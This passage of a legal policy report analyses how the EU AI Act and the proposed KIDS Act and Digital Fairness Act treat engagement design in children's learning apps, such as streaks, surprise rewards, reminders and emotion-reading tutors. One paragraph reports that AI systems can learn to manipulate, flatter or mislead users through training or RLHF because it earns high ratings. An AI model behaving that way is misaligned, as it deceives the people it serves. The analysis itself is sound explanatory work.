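| Behaviour | The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision | The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially |
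| Harm | The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | The same |

A practice must meet all four conditions at once, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, also explains in *Prohibited practices*. The conditions must also form a causal chain. If an app uses a trick and the children using it sleep badly, an authority still needs a plausible case that the trick changed their behaviour and that this change made them sleep badly.

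The EU AI Act's rules on manipulative and emotion-reading systems apply to the company that makes the software and to any organisation that uses it, so both a school and its supplier can break the law. The rules still apply if the software is given away under an open-source licence.

The condition about method was originally much narrower. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a think tank analysis, the European Commission's proposal mentioned only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament's amendments sought to add manipulative and deceptive ones. The change matters for learning software because few maths apps use subliminal techniques, such as flashing images too briefly for a child to see. The Commission describes purposefully manipulative techniques as ones designed to influence behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy, or that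 objectively aim to do so. They typically exploit biases, psychological weaknesses or the person's situation. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

The Act also covers techniques that aren't hidden, if people notice the influence but can't control or resist it. On this point, the Act is closer to Noggle's account of manipulation than to that of Susser and colleagues.

Material distortion means a substantial effect on behaviour. The European Commission borrows the test from consumer law and asks how the practice would affect an average member of the group it targets. For an app aimed at seven-year-olds, that presumably means an average seven-year-old. When the software tailors its influence so closely that an average is uninformative, an authority can examine the effect on a specific person instead. This could matter a great deal, because the records from Math Garden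 showed that repeated errors made some children far more likely to quit than others, and children may vary as much in how they respond to rewards.

### Why the ban on exploiting children needs less proof

Under Article 5(1)(a), an authority has to show that the technique appreciably impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision. According to the European Commission, making such a decision requires a person to understand the options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. A six-year-old can't do this for a reward schedule. A company could therefore argue that its software impaired nothing, because the child had no such ability to begin with.

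Article 5(1)(b) does not include this requirement, so that argument does not apply. The Commission reasons that children's vulnerabilities already reduce their capacity to make informed decisions and leave them less able than adults to protect themselves. The authority must still show that the software exploited a vulnerability, changed behaviour substantially and made significant harm likely.

The vulnerability also has to result from the child's age. The European Commission counts everyone under 18 as a child, and lists weaknesses such as poor self-control, a preference for instant gratification and a tendency to become attached to AI characters. Adults can also become attached to features such as streaks. The guidelines apply Article 5(1)(a) to techniques that work regardless of people's particular vulnerabilities, and Article 5(1)(b) to systems that target children or set out to exploit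 their weaknesses. A guilt-inducing reminder written for adults that reaches a nine-year-old would probably fall under Article 5(1)(a), while the same message in an app made for nine-year-olds would probably fall under Article 5(1)(b).

### Manipulation that nobody intended

Both bans apply when a system has "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so an authority doesn't have to prove intent. The European Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that is meant to encourage healthy habits but leads some users to exercise dangerously, without rest or water. Although the harm was unintended, the ban would still apply if the company had not taken appropriate steps to prevent it.

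The guidelines also cover software that learns to manipulate during training. A system may pick up manipulative techniques from training data that contain many examples of them. It may also learn them through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers people rate highly. Flattering or misleading someone can earn a high rating. A system can also learn to deceive because deception makes it better at its assigned task.

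This settles, for legal purposes, the philosophers' dispute over messages that an algorithm selects without anyone intending to manipulate, because the effect is enough under the Act. The guidelines do not discuss programs that choose reminders, like Duolingo's, but such a program can also select a manipulative message because it works best.

The European Commission would not treat a system as purposefully manipulative if the manipulation was "merely incidental" and the provider had taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. A company that reviewed its winning messages, removed the ones that upset children and limited evening notifications could use this exception. A company that judged its messages only by how many children returned would find it harder to do so.

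### The game with unpredictable rewards

The guidelines' examples of banned systems include a game that uses AI to analyse each child's behaviour and preferences, then creates personalised and unpredictable rewards to encourage excessive play. This closely resembles the engagement design described in earlier sections. The European Commission says the game exploits children's limited grasp of long-term consequences, their susceptibility to pressure and their weak self-control. It lists possible effects including too little exercise and sleep, worse eyesight, trouble concentrating, poor results at school and social difficulties.

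The example describes a game designed to be highly addictive, with severe and long-lasting consequences, so it assumes the facts that would be hardest to establish in a real case. It does not ban unpredictable rewards. The Commission then adds that toys, games and learning applications in general are not affected by the ban unless they meet every condition. It also accepts that companies may legitimately pursue engagement if they respect children's autonomy and safety and cause no significant harm.

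A learning app with a mystery box is therefore very different from the Commission's example. The reward experiments did not show the kind of harm the example describes, so an authority would need evidence about the particular app.

Two other examples are relevant to apps with characters. In one, an AI toy offers children digital rewards and praise for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, where the harm is physical and easy to recognise. In the other, a system imitates human emotions when it talks to children, which can encourage unhealthy attachment and distort their understanding of real relationships. The European Commission links this to anxiety and dependence. A cartoon fox that appears twice a day with a scripted line is a much weaker case than a companion that talks with a child for hours.

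### What counts as lawful persuasion

The European Commission's guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which the Act allows. They compare the two on several points but do not give a single definition.

| Point of comparison | Persuasion | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Explains the system's aims and how it works | Usually relies on hidden techniques |
| Information | Is accurate and helps the person weigh the choice | Often exploits weaknesses or biases |
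| Benefit | Serves both sides | Often serves the manipulator at the person's expense |
| Consent | The person knows about the influence and can refuse it | The person doesn't know about the technique or its effect |
| Other law | Complies with rules such as those on data protection | Gets round them |

Persuasion can appeal to emotion as well as reason, so a cheerful mascot is not a problem in itself. The guidelines also treat personalised recommendations as persuasion when the algorithm is transparent and users can control it.

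The comparison combines several of the philosophical accounts without ranking them. Openness and consent come from the view that manipulation is hidden influence, and benefit comes from the view that it depends on who gains. If a charity's reading app hides how it times its reminders, but the reminders help children learn, the app does badly on openness and well on benefit. The guidelines don't explain which should prevail. In practice the app would probably not be prohibited, because the reminders are unlikely to do significant harm.

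According to the European Commission, a system that uses subliminal techniques to teach a foreign language faster is not manipulative if it operates transparently and the user freely consents. Subliminal techniques work outside awareness by definition, so a learner who has agreed to them still can't notice or resist them as they happen. Sunstein's cinema audience was in a similar position, but the language learner has chosen the techniques for her own purpose, which makes her more like his alcoholic who asks for help to quit.

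The example is much harder to apply to a child. An eight-year-old can't give informed consent to subliminal teaching, and the guidelines do not cover whether a parent could give it for her. They mention consent by legal representatives in connection with medical treatment, but language teaching is not medical treatment. A parent's agreement would presumably matter to some extent, though, as discussed earlier, parents may not know what they are agreeing to.

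### One maths app in three versions

Suppose a company sells a maths app to families with nine-year-olds. The basic version estimates each child's ability and chooses problems she has a 75% chance of getting right. Children use it for an average of 20 minutes a day.

The company then adds surprise rewards. The software learns which prizes each child likes and how long she will keep going without one, and delivers the prizes at unpredictable moments. Average use rises to 35 minutes a day, mostly in the afternoon, and the company finds no sign of ill effects.

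In the final version the software is identical, but the company's records show that many children now play after ten o'clock on school nights. Parents have written to complain that their children are exhausted. An internal comparison with children who don't get the surprise rewards shows that the rewards are the cause. The company leaves them on because they help sell subscriptions.

The table applies Article 5(1)(b) to these invented cases.

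| Condition | Difficulty tuning only | Surprise rewards added | Surprise rewards with known sleep loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Exploits a weakness due to age | No | Arguably | Probably |
| Materially distorts behaviour | No | Arguably | Probably |
| Significant harm likely | No | No evidence of it | Probably, if the loss is large and frequent |
| Breaks the ban | No | Probably not | Probably |

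Difficulty tuning is easy to classify as non-exploitative. It affects which problem a child sees but has no evident connection to a vulnerability of childhood, and the European Commission lists AI systems that support children's learning among those that are not exploitative. The classification could change if the company used the same software to make children fail and then sell them hints, as in the earlier example.

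Use has risen by 75% with the surprise rewards, which is a substantial change in behaviour. It is less clear whether the change is a distortion, since a better story would also keep children reading for longer. The guidelines define exploitation as using a vulnerability "in a manner that is harmful", so if nobody can point to harm, the company can dispute the condition about method as well as the one about harm.

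The answer changes if the same design causes sleep loss. Suppose a child loses 45 minutes of sleep on three nights a week for a 12-week term, or 27 hours in all. To judge whether a harm is significant, the European Commission considers its severity, how it accumulates, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and how long it lasts. Short-term, reversible effects count for less unless they occur often. Harm that would be minor for adults may be significant for children. One late night would clearly fall short of the threshold, but a term of repeated sleep loss across thousands of nine-year-olds would give an authority a reasonable case. No court has decided where the threshold lies.

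The company's knowledge is not one of the formal conditions, but it makes the case easier to prove. Authorities have to consider whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. A company that chose not to look at late-night use could still be liable, because the test is what it could have foreseen, but an authority would have less evidence. The company would have a better defence if the children were tired for reasons it could not foresee or control, such as a new baby in the house.

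The app's provider could also fix the problem easily by switching off the rewards at seven in the evening. That might be enough to make the app lawful under Article 5, even though the rewards would work as before for the rest of the day, because the ban deals more with a design's consequences than with the design itself.

Other harms would be harder to establish. A child whose app keeps her on easy problems might learn less maths, but learning slightly less over a year is unlikely to be significant harm by itself, even though the Commission lists poor school performance among the effects in its example of an addictive game. Wasting the price of a Prodigy membership is also unlikely to qualify, because most families would find the loss annoying but not ruinous.

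### When a streak is not an AI system

These rules apply only to AI systems, which Article 3 defines as systems that infer, from the input they receive, how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A fixed streak counter adds up days and resets without inferring anything, so it probably falls outside the Act, however much a child dreads losing her streak.

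The same reasoning would exclude many of the features described earlier, including Prodigy's treasure chests if they appear by a fixed rule. Math Garden's difficulty system is harder to classify because its formula is fixed, but it infers each child's ability from her answers.

For the bedtime reminder, the streak itself may be outside the Act while the software that picks the message and the time is inside it. A company could run a learning algorithm for a month, discover that the sad fox at 8.15 works best, and then program the app to send every child that message at that time. The children would have the same experience as before, but the finished app might no longer contain an AI system under the Act's definition. The Act would still cover the month of testing, and a court might object to the workaround.

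### Tutors that react to boredom or frustration

Software could try to detect when a pupil is losing patience by watching her face, listening to her voice or measuring how she types, then offer an easier problem or suggest a break, as a human tutor might. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons.

The ban on emotion recognition in schools applies even when a system causes no harm. A school could not use a camera-based tutor that recognises frustration even if its responses were supportive and pupils learned more. The Act's preamble gives two reasons, which the European Commission repeats. The first is that the science behind emotion recognition is doubtful, since people express feelings differently across cultures and situations. The second is that pupils are in a weak position to object to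 a system their school imposes.

The guidelines interpret emotions broadly and specifically mention systems that infer students' interest and attention, so a company can't avoid the ban by calling its product an attention monitor. But the ban only covers inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour, such as facial expressions, voice, posture or typing rhythm. The table shows how this applies to a tutor that a school requires its pupils to use.

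| What the tutor does | Likely position under Article 5(1)(f) |
|---|---|
| Infers boredom from a pupil's face or posture | Banned |
| Infers frustration from tone of voice or typing rhythm | Banned |
| Infers frustration from the words a pupil has typed | Allowed, because text is not biometric data |
| Predicts that a pupil will quit after several wrong answers | Probably allowed |
| Notes that a pupil is smiling, without inferring a feeling | Allowed |
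| Detects that a pupil is tired | Allowed, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state |

The European Commission gives direct examples for most of these, but not for the prediction based on wrong answers. Answers record what a pupil knows, so they seem closer to text than to a facial expression. The time she takes over each answer is harder to classify, because fine-grained timing begins to resemble typing rhythm.

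A chatbot tutor can therefore still respond when a child writes "I hate fractions". If she speaks to it, the tutor can infer her feelings from a transcript but not from her tone of voice. The rule protects pupils from cameras and microphones that monitor their feelings, but not from a company that works out from a child's answers when she is most frustrated and shows her an offer then. The Act would prohibit that only if it met the conditions of the manipulation bans, including significant harm.

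The European Commission's guidelines give the example of an online language app with emotion recognition. People may use it on their own outside an education institution, but a school may not require its students to use it. The guidelines apply this rule to online and mixed teaching as well as classrooms, so homework in such an app would presumably break the rule even if the child did the work at home. The rule might not cover a private tutoring app, because education institutions normally have official accreditation and the app's provider may not.

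The ban on emotion recognition in education has narrow exceptions. Schools may use it to help pupils with autism or to make lessons more accessible to blind or deaf pupils. Under the guidelines, systems for therapeutic use should be certified medical devices. The guidelines rule out monitoring for stress, burnout, depression, motivation or satisfaction with learning, so a school could not justify a boredom detector as a well-being measure. The safety exception covers only threats to life and health. Emotion recognition is also allowed in role-play exercises, for example to train actors or teachers, if the results can't affect the student's assessment.

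Emotion recognition that falls outside the ban is still high-risk, even in an app that a family chooses for itself. heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* reports that the European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems puts smartwatches that detect feelings from data such as heart rate in the same category. The bans on manipulation may also apply. The Commission describes it as manipulation for a system to secretly infer consumers' emotions so that it can offer them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy.

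### Software that grades or places pupils

The Act also treats some AI systems in education as high-risk because they can affect the course of a person's life. The category covers systems for admissions, evaluating what students have learned, deciding what level of education suits them, and detecting cheating in tests. Companies can sell these systems, but have to manage their risks, check data quality, explain how the systems work and allow for human oversight.

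The part about evaluation is the most relevant to adaptive practice. Its wording includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes and use them to steer a student's learning in an education institution. On its face, that describes any school maths program that estimates ability and chooses the next problem. The European Commission's examples suggest a narrower reading that depends mainly on whether the software influences grades or placement. The table draws on the Commission's page *Education and vocational training*, which lists examples for companies and schools.

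| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Language app that learners use by choice, with no certificate | No |
| Tool that corrects pronunciation and plays no part in grading | No |
| Learning companion that adjusts pace and material for pupils with dyslexia or ADHD, and plays no part in grading | No |
| Learning assistant whose reports help a teacher decide final grades | Yes |
| Placement tool that recommends a beginner, intermediate or advanced class | Yes |

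A school could therefore change a product's status by using its scores differently. If a teacher uses Math Garden only for practice, the examples suggest that it is not high-risk. If the company markets its ability ratings as a basis for report grades or for dividing a class into sets, it probably is high-risk. Classification under the Act depends on what the provider intends the system for, so the status is less certain if a teacher uses the ratings for grades without the company's encouragement.

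There is also an exception for systems that do minor tasks, such as averaging marks a teacher has already given or checking an exam for ambiguous wording. According to the European Commission, the exception doesn't cover systems that profile individuals. An adaptive tutor that builds a detailed record of each child therefore probably wouldn't qualify.

These rules do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act to delay them. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that the amendment was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. The rules for education will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The delay doesn't affect the ban on inferring pupils' emotions, which has applied since February 2025.

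The guidance on what counts as high-risk is also unfinished. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May, more than three months later than expected. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, another law firm's summary, notes that companies could comment until 23 June, that the guidelines have no formal timetable for adoption, and that they will not be binding even once adopted. A company that builds a school product around the draft's examples takes a small risk that they will change.

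The high-risk rules would address manipulation only indirectly. They could require a company to document how its software assesses pupils, which would give auditors a record to examine. They would not stop the company from adding surprise rewards, and they may never apply to a freemium game that plays no part in grading.

### Fines and enforcement so far

The Act's highest fines are for the practices banned in Article 5. A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit once turnover exceeds €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, which include many makers of learning apps, the limit is the lower of the two figures. A small company with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €700,000. Each EU country decides to what extent it will fine public bodies, such as state schools.

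National authorities enforce the bans, and anyone who suspects a violation can complain to them. A parent would not have to prove that her own child was harmed. When a case involves more than one country, the authority must inform the Commission, which can decide whether the system is banned so that all countries treat it alike.

There has been little visible enforcement. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026), a September announcement by Denmark's digital agency, reports that the agency has completed its first inspections for banned AI practices, which included the telemarketing industry. As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have fined anyone under Article 5, and there is no known case about a children's learning app. It is too early to tell whether this reflects good behaviour, slow authorities or conditions that are too hard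 to prove.

The Commission has separate powers over general-purpose AI models, the kind that many chatbot tutors are built on. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million. These powers cover the underlying model, and Article 5 would still apply to a tutor built on it that exploited children.

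Lawmakers have extended Article 5 since it took effect, but the additions do not concern engagement design. They ban AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or material showing child sexual abuse, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026 (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

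### The argument over significant harm

The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the harm condition in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), before the Act was final. They argued that harm can build up without any single event being serious enough to cross a threshold, which makes the harm difficult to prove. Their argument fits a child's regular use of an app well, because no one session does much damage and after a year it is hard to separate the app's effects from everything else in the child's life.

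The guidelines partly address this criticism. The European Commission accepts that psychological harm can accumulate unnoticed and tells authorities to consider cumulative effects. An authority can also act before harm occurs if significant harm is reasonably likely. But it still needs evidence connecting a design to such harm, which the audits and experiments on children's apps do not provide.

Another criticism concerns which harms count. In *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act* (2022), Matija Franklin and colleagues considered harm to a person's time as well as physical and psychological harm. The final Act added financial harm but did not name lost time. This omission is important for learning software because engagement design increases the time children spend on it. If surprise rewards keep a child on the maths app for 15 more minutes every afternoon and teach nothing,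 the child loses about 90 hours a year, and the ban probably doesn't apply unless those hours lead to some other serious harm. Susser and colleagues' account suggests a more basic objection, because they hold that hidden influence harms the way a person makes decisions, whatever happens afterwards.

The European Commission argues that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because violations interfere the most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines. It also wants to leave room for innovation and give companies legal certainty. The seriousness of the violations seems a better reason for a broad reading than a narrow one, but the other concerns are reasonable. A ban on every manipulative feature, with fines of up to 7% of turnover, could deter companies from using harmless stickers and useful reminders. A sad cartoon character also seems out of place on a list of banned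 practices that includes social scoring and scraping facial images from the internet.

For children, however, the guidelines recommend a precautionary approach when there is uncertainty and a potential for significant harm, and state that a risk acceptable for adults is often unacceptable for children. An authority could use this passage to act against the app that keeps children up at night before anyone had measured the damage to their health. It would have more trouble using the passage against the version that only takes up their afternoons. For such milder cases, the Commission relies on other EU laws, including consumer law, which has no threshold of significant harm.

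## The EU's proposed rules on addictive design

The AI Act probably permits a maths app that takes up a child's afternoons without otherwise harming her, so any limit on it has to come from other laws. In autumn 2026 the European Commission proposed two laws that would restrict "addictive design", its term for features said to lead to compulsive or excessive use. The KIDS Act, proposed in September, concerns children on certain online services. The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November as COM(2026) 1100, concerns how businesses treat consumers of all ages.

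Neither text is law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to agree on both and may change them considerably.

"Addictive design" had no official legal definition as of August 2025, according to *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025), a guide by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Fernandes and Palumbo point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026) that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term in their operative provisions, the articles that create legal duties.

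### The law in force

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 applies to businesses that deal with consumers, including those that sell learning apps to families. It bans misleading and aggressive practices and lists some that are always unfair, including advertisements that directly urge children to buy something or to persuade their parents to buy it. The American complaint against Prodigy had to rely on voluntary industry guidelines to challenge such advertising. In the EU, a message telling a child to ask a parent for a membership would be much harder to defend.

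The directive protects consumers' "transactional decisions", so it is less useful when nobody buys anything. The Commission already interprets these decisions to include continuing to use a service, but its guidance does not bind courts. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, a Commission review of consumer law found little EU legislation tailored to addictive design. It also concluded that the existing rules were not clear or effective enough, and that minors were at particular risk.

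The Digital Services Act also has rules on design, in Articles 25 and 28, but they apply only to online platforms, meaning services that store what users post and show it to the public. A site where pupils publish their own games or flashcards is a platform, but Math Garden is not, because children only answer problems there. A language app with a feed of friends' achievements is a borderline case, because the Act disregards sharing features that are minor and purely ancillary.

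Article 25 bans platform interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. It excludes practices that the 2005 directive or data protection law already covers, so it adds little for a learning platform that sells to families. Article 28 requires platforms accessible to minors to protect minors' privacy, safety and security. The Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on this duty in July 2025 (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). One recommendation is to turn off by default features that can contribute to excessive use. But Article 28 exempts micro and small enterprises, which probably include many makers of learning apps.

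Very large platforms also have to assess and reduce systemic risks. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the Act, citing its endless feed, autoplay, push notifications and recommendations. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the harm as prolonged, compulsive use. The case suggests that EU law can already cover notifications and feeds on the biggest services, but hardly any learning products are large enough for these duties to apply.

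### The KIDS Act

The KIDS Act would cover social networks, video-sharing platforms, online games, AI companions, general chatbots and app stores. These services would have to apply the Act's protections to every user unless they establish that the user is over 18.

Article 9, the main rule on addictive design, would, according to Galissaire, ban social media and video-sharing platforms from designing or running their services in ways "intended or likely" to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. An authority could therefore act without proving intent, as it can under the AI Act's manipulation bans. The listed features include autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications designed to pull minors back, and rewards for posting. They also include mechanisms that press users to return regularly or risk losing benefits, a description that fits streaks.

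However, on this account Article 9 would probably not apply to a language app's streak, because the app is neither a social network nor a video-sharing platform. A maths game is more likely to face some of the Act's other duties. *EU Kids Act* (2026), from the French games-industry site AFJV, reports that the proposal extends child-protection rules to the design of online games, including their engagement mechanisms. Steininger's *EU Kids Act* (2026) adds that games companies would bear the burden of proof for child protection. The practical effect may still be limited, because the proposal uses PEGI, Europe's existing age-rating system, as a benchmark.

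A general chatbot that a pupil uses for homework would fall under the Act, but a tutoring chatbot that only discusses fractions might not count as general. The authorities that supervise the AI Act would enforce the rules.

### The Digital Fairness Act

The Digital Fairness Act would repeal the 2005 directive, carry over its substance and add a chapter on digital services. Because it is a regulation, it would apply in every member state without national laws to implement it.

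*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that Article 17, on addictive design, names autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI as features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) also lists misleading push notifications, and notes that the Commission could add more features later. In most cases, companies could keep these features if they let consumers switch them off.

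Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that Article 3(3) would write into law that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. An authority could then challenge a design that takes up a child's time without costing her parents money.

Article 10 is stricter. It would ban online interfaces designed or run "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distorts their economic behaviour. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that this ban resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act but applies to every trader with an online interface, not just platforms. A separate blacklist would ban ten deceptive practices in all circumstances, including fake notifications, needlessly complicated ways to refuse, and repeated attempts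 to make people reverse a decision.

The Act would also ban companies from selling minors paid loot boxes, which are purchases with random contents, and pay-to-win or pay-to-progress offers in games. Under Article 14, companies would have to show the real-money value of anything priced in a virtual currency that people can buy. If a game sold 1,000 gems for €5, an item costing 400 gems would need a price of €2 beside it. If a product targets minors, or the company knows that minors use it, these currencies would be off by default for minors until a parent approved.

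Petrov (2026) writes in *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* that the biggest open question for players is how many games count as aimed at minors. The question is easier for learning products, because companies such as Prodigy and Duolingo could not plausibly deny knowing that minors use their products.

Article 12 may matter more for adaptive software than the rules on loot boxes. It would ban advertising that relies on profiling when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor. This would arguably stop a maths game from using a nine-year-old's mistakes to time a membership offer, even without the significant harm that the AI Act requires for a ban, because the game would be using her profile to advertise to her. Companies would not have to collect extra data to work out a user's age, though, so a ten-year-old who enters an adult's birth year could lose this protection.

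The table compares the two proposals.

| | KIDS Act | Digital Fairness Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Social networks, video-sharing platforms, online games, AI companions, general chatbots, app stores | Traders dealing with consumers |
| Main rule on addictive design | Ban for minors on social networks and video-sharing platforms | Off switch for consumers |
| Features closest to learning apps | Notifications that pull minors back; losing benefits by staying away | Streaks; misleading notifications; certain AI interactions |
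| Spending by minors | Safeguards for economic transactions | No paid loot boxes or pay-to-win; paid virtual currencies off by default |
| Enforcement | Mostly through authorities for the Digital Services Act and AI Act | National consumer authorities, and the Commission in large cases |

A companion proposal on enforcement would let the Commission investigate large cross-border cases itself and fine companies up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or €3 million for a company with a turnover of €50 million. In coordinated national cases, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, or €400,000 if the same company's turnover there were €10 million. The Digital Fairness Act would apply 12 months after it enters into force, which EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers short for a law that requires so many companies to redesign their interfaces.

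### A streak, a surprise reward and a reminder

Suppose a nine-year-old learns Spanish at home on an app that her parents pay for. The app is not an online game or a platform. The table shows how the proposals would probably treat several of its features.

| Feature | KIDS Act | Digital Fairness Act |
|---|---|---|
| Daily streak that resets | Resembles a banned feature, but the app is probably not a covered service | Needs an off switch |
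| Surprise sticker for finishing a lesson | Probably not covered | Not a paid loot box; needs an off switch only if Article 17 covers it |
| Random prize bought with gems that cost money | Probably not covered | Probably banned for minors if the rule extends beyond games |
| Plain, accurate reminder at 4 p.m. | Probably not covered | Probably allowed |
| Reminder at 8.15 p.m. from a weeping fox | Resembles a banned feature, but the app is probably not a covered service | Possibly banned under Article 10; otherwise probably needs an off switch |

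The switch for the streak could work well or badly depending on its design. If turning off the streak deletes a 40-day count, a child might leave it on to avoid losing the number. A better version would hide the count and let her restore it. A company might also show the fox in tears when she opens the settings, which would probably break Article 29's ban on any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new rules.

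The loot-box ban addresses the risk that children will spend money on chance, so it wouldn't cover a free surprise sticker, even one that keeps a child playing for longer. The sticker would have to fall under Article 17 instead. Random rewards are not among the features that Domínguez de Olazábal and Ströbele Romero list, so an authority might have to show that the sticker encouraged compulsive or excessive use, or the Commission might have to add random rewards to the list.

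The blacklist's ban on fake notifications may not apply to the fox's message, since it might cover only alerts about events that never happened. Article 10 is more promising because it covers manipulation as well as deception. It doesn't require significant harm, and it would apply even if the company had fixed the time and message in advance and used no AI. But authorities would still have to decide what "manipulate" means, and Susser, Noggle and Sunstein disagree about that.

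The table also suggests a gap between the two proposals. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, was asked why it would ban addictive features for children but not adults, and she replied that many adults like them. According to Ströbele Romero, her example was streaks for exercise or language learning. Her answer depends on the KIDS Act protecting children from such streaks. If Article 9 is limited to social media and video-sharing platforms, a child on a language app might get only the same off switch as an adult. Lawmakers could close the gap by extending Article 9 to any service with child accounts, or by requiring streaks to be off by default on those accounts.

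### Education and school purchases

The Digital Fairness Act does not appear to exempt educational services as a category. The special exceptions it carries over from the 2005 directive concern financial services, immovable property, doorstep selling and commercial excursions. Virkkunen also used language learning as an example, which suggests that the Commission expects Article 17 to cover learning apps.

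The KIDS Act, by contrast, applies only to the kinds of service it lists. Galissaire's account mentions no exemption for education, but the Act would not cover a reading app that is not a game, chatbot or platform anyway. If "online game" has its ordinary meaning, the Act would cover Prodigy even though the game teaches maths.

Software that a school buys is harder to classify. EU consumer law defines a consumer as a natural person acting outside their trade or profession, which excludes schools. The full title of the Digital Fairness Act refers to "business-to-consumer commercial practices", so the act would not cover a vendor's sale to a school. If a salesperson exaggerated a product's test results to a head teacher, the school would need to rely on contract law or other rules.

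The pupil is a natural person, but it is unclear whether the vendor deals with her as a consumer, since her family did not choose the product or pay for it. Counting continued use as a transactional decision may not help much either, because the teacher usually decides when she stops using the product in class. The rules could therefore require an off switch for streaks in the version sold to families but perhaps not in the school version. A school that wants the switch would be wise to require it in its contract with the vendor.

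The position changes when the school version promotes something to families. Prodigy used its 4 p.m. prize wheel to promote a consumer product, even though the child saw the message in a lesson. An authority could reasonably treat this promotion as a dealing between a trader and a consumer, whatever the school's contract said.

### Whether addictive design is a real category

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, rejects the idea behind both proposals. ITIF (2026) calls addictive design a "made-up category" and says that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction and that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder. It also considers the definition circular, because defining addictive features by "compulsive" or "excessive" use leaves open whether any engaging book or television series is addictive.

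The point about clinical evidence is partly valid for learning apps. Neither Duolingo's experiments with streaks and reminders nor the Australian experiment with preschoolers showed addiction. The World Health Organization recognises gaming disorder, but that doesn't establish that a particular streak or reward causes it. The summary of *Addictive online design* (2026), a report by the Commission's own Joint Research Centre, refers to "potential" problematic use and to gaps in the evidence.

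However, a law can restrict a harmful design without proof that it causes a medical condition. The proposals reportedly refer to how people use a service and do not require a diagnosis. A rule about features that make it hard to stop using a service can still have a basis even if "addictive" is a poor name for it.

The objection about circularity is harder to answer, particularly for "excessive". Forty minutes of Spanish might be too much for one child but enjoyable for another. "Compulsive" is easier to test, because researchers can compare what people intended to do with what they did. If children said they wanted to do one lesson but regularly did four, and stopped after one when the company removed the points boost, that would be reasonable evidence that the boost caused compulsive use. Clear tests like this would also reduce the inconsistent enforcement that ITIF predicts. A Californian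 ruling on design rules for children, covered in the next section, also dealt with vague wording.

Industry groups object for other reasons. Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026) reports that two European games associations called the restrictions on loot boxes, virtual currencies and retention features unworkable and disproportionate. Apple, Google, TikTok and others had already argued in the public consultation that existing law covers the harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. Domínguez de Olazábal partly agrees, saying that consumer law often does prohibit deceptive design, but she adds that the practices spread anyway because authorities had to carry out a complex assessment to establish unfairness. This is a good argument for a blacklist, which removes the need for that assessment, but a weaker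 one for Article 17, since existing law does not clearly prohibit streaks.

### Who should have to switch features off

Domínguez de Olazábal works for European Digital Rights, a campaign group that wants stronger rules. She mainly objects that Article 17 leaves too much to users. The Commission considered turning attention-maximising features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. She cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred to opt in to such features. The figure excludes people who opposed action, and people who answer consultations rarely represent the wider public, so it doesn't show what most Europeans want.

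She also fears that confusing settings will annoy people until politicians blame the law, as happened with cookie banners. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the Act for the Greens in the European Parliament, has made the same comparison. Virkkunen replies that the option to switch features off must be "very visible".

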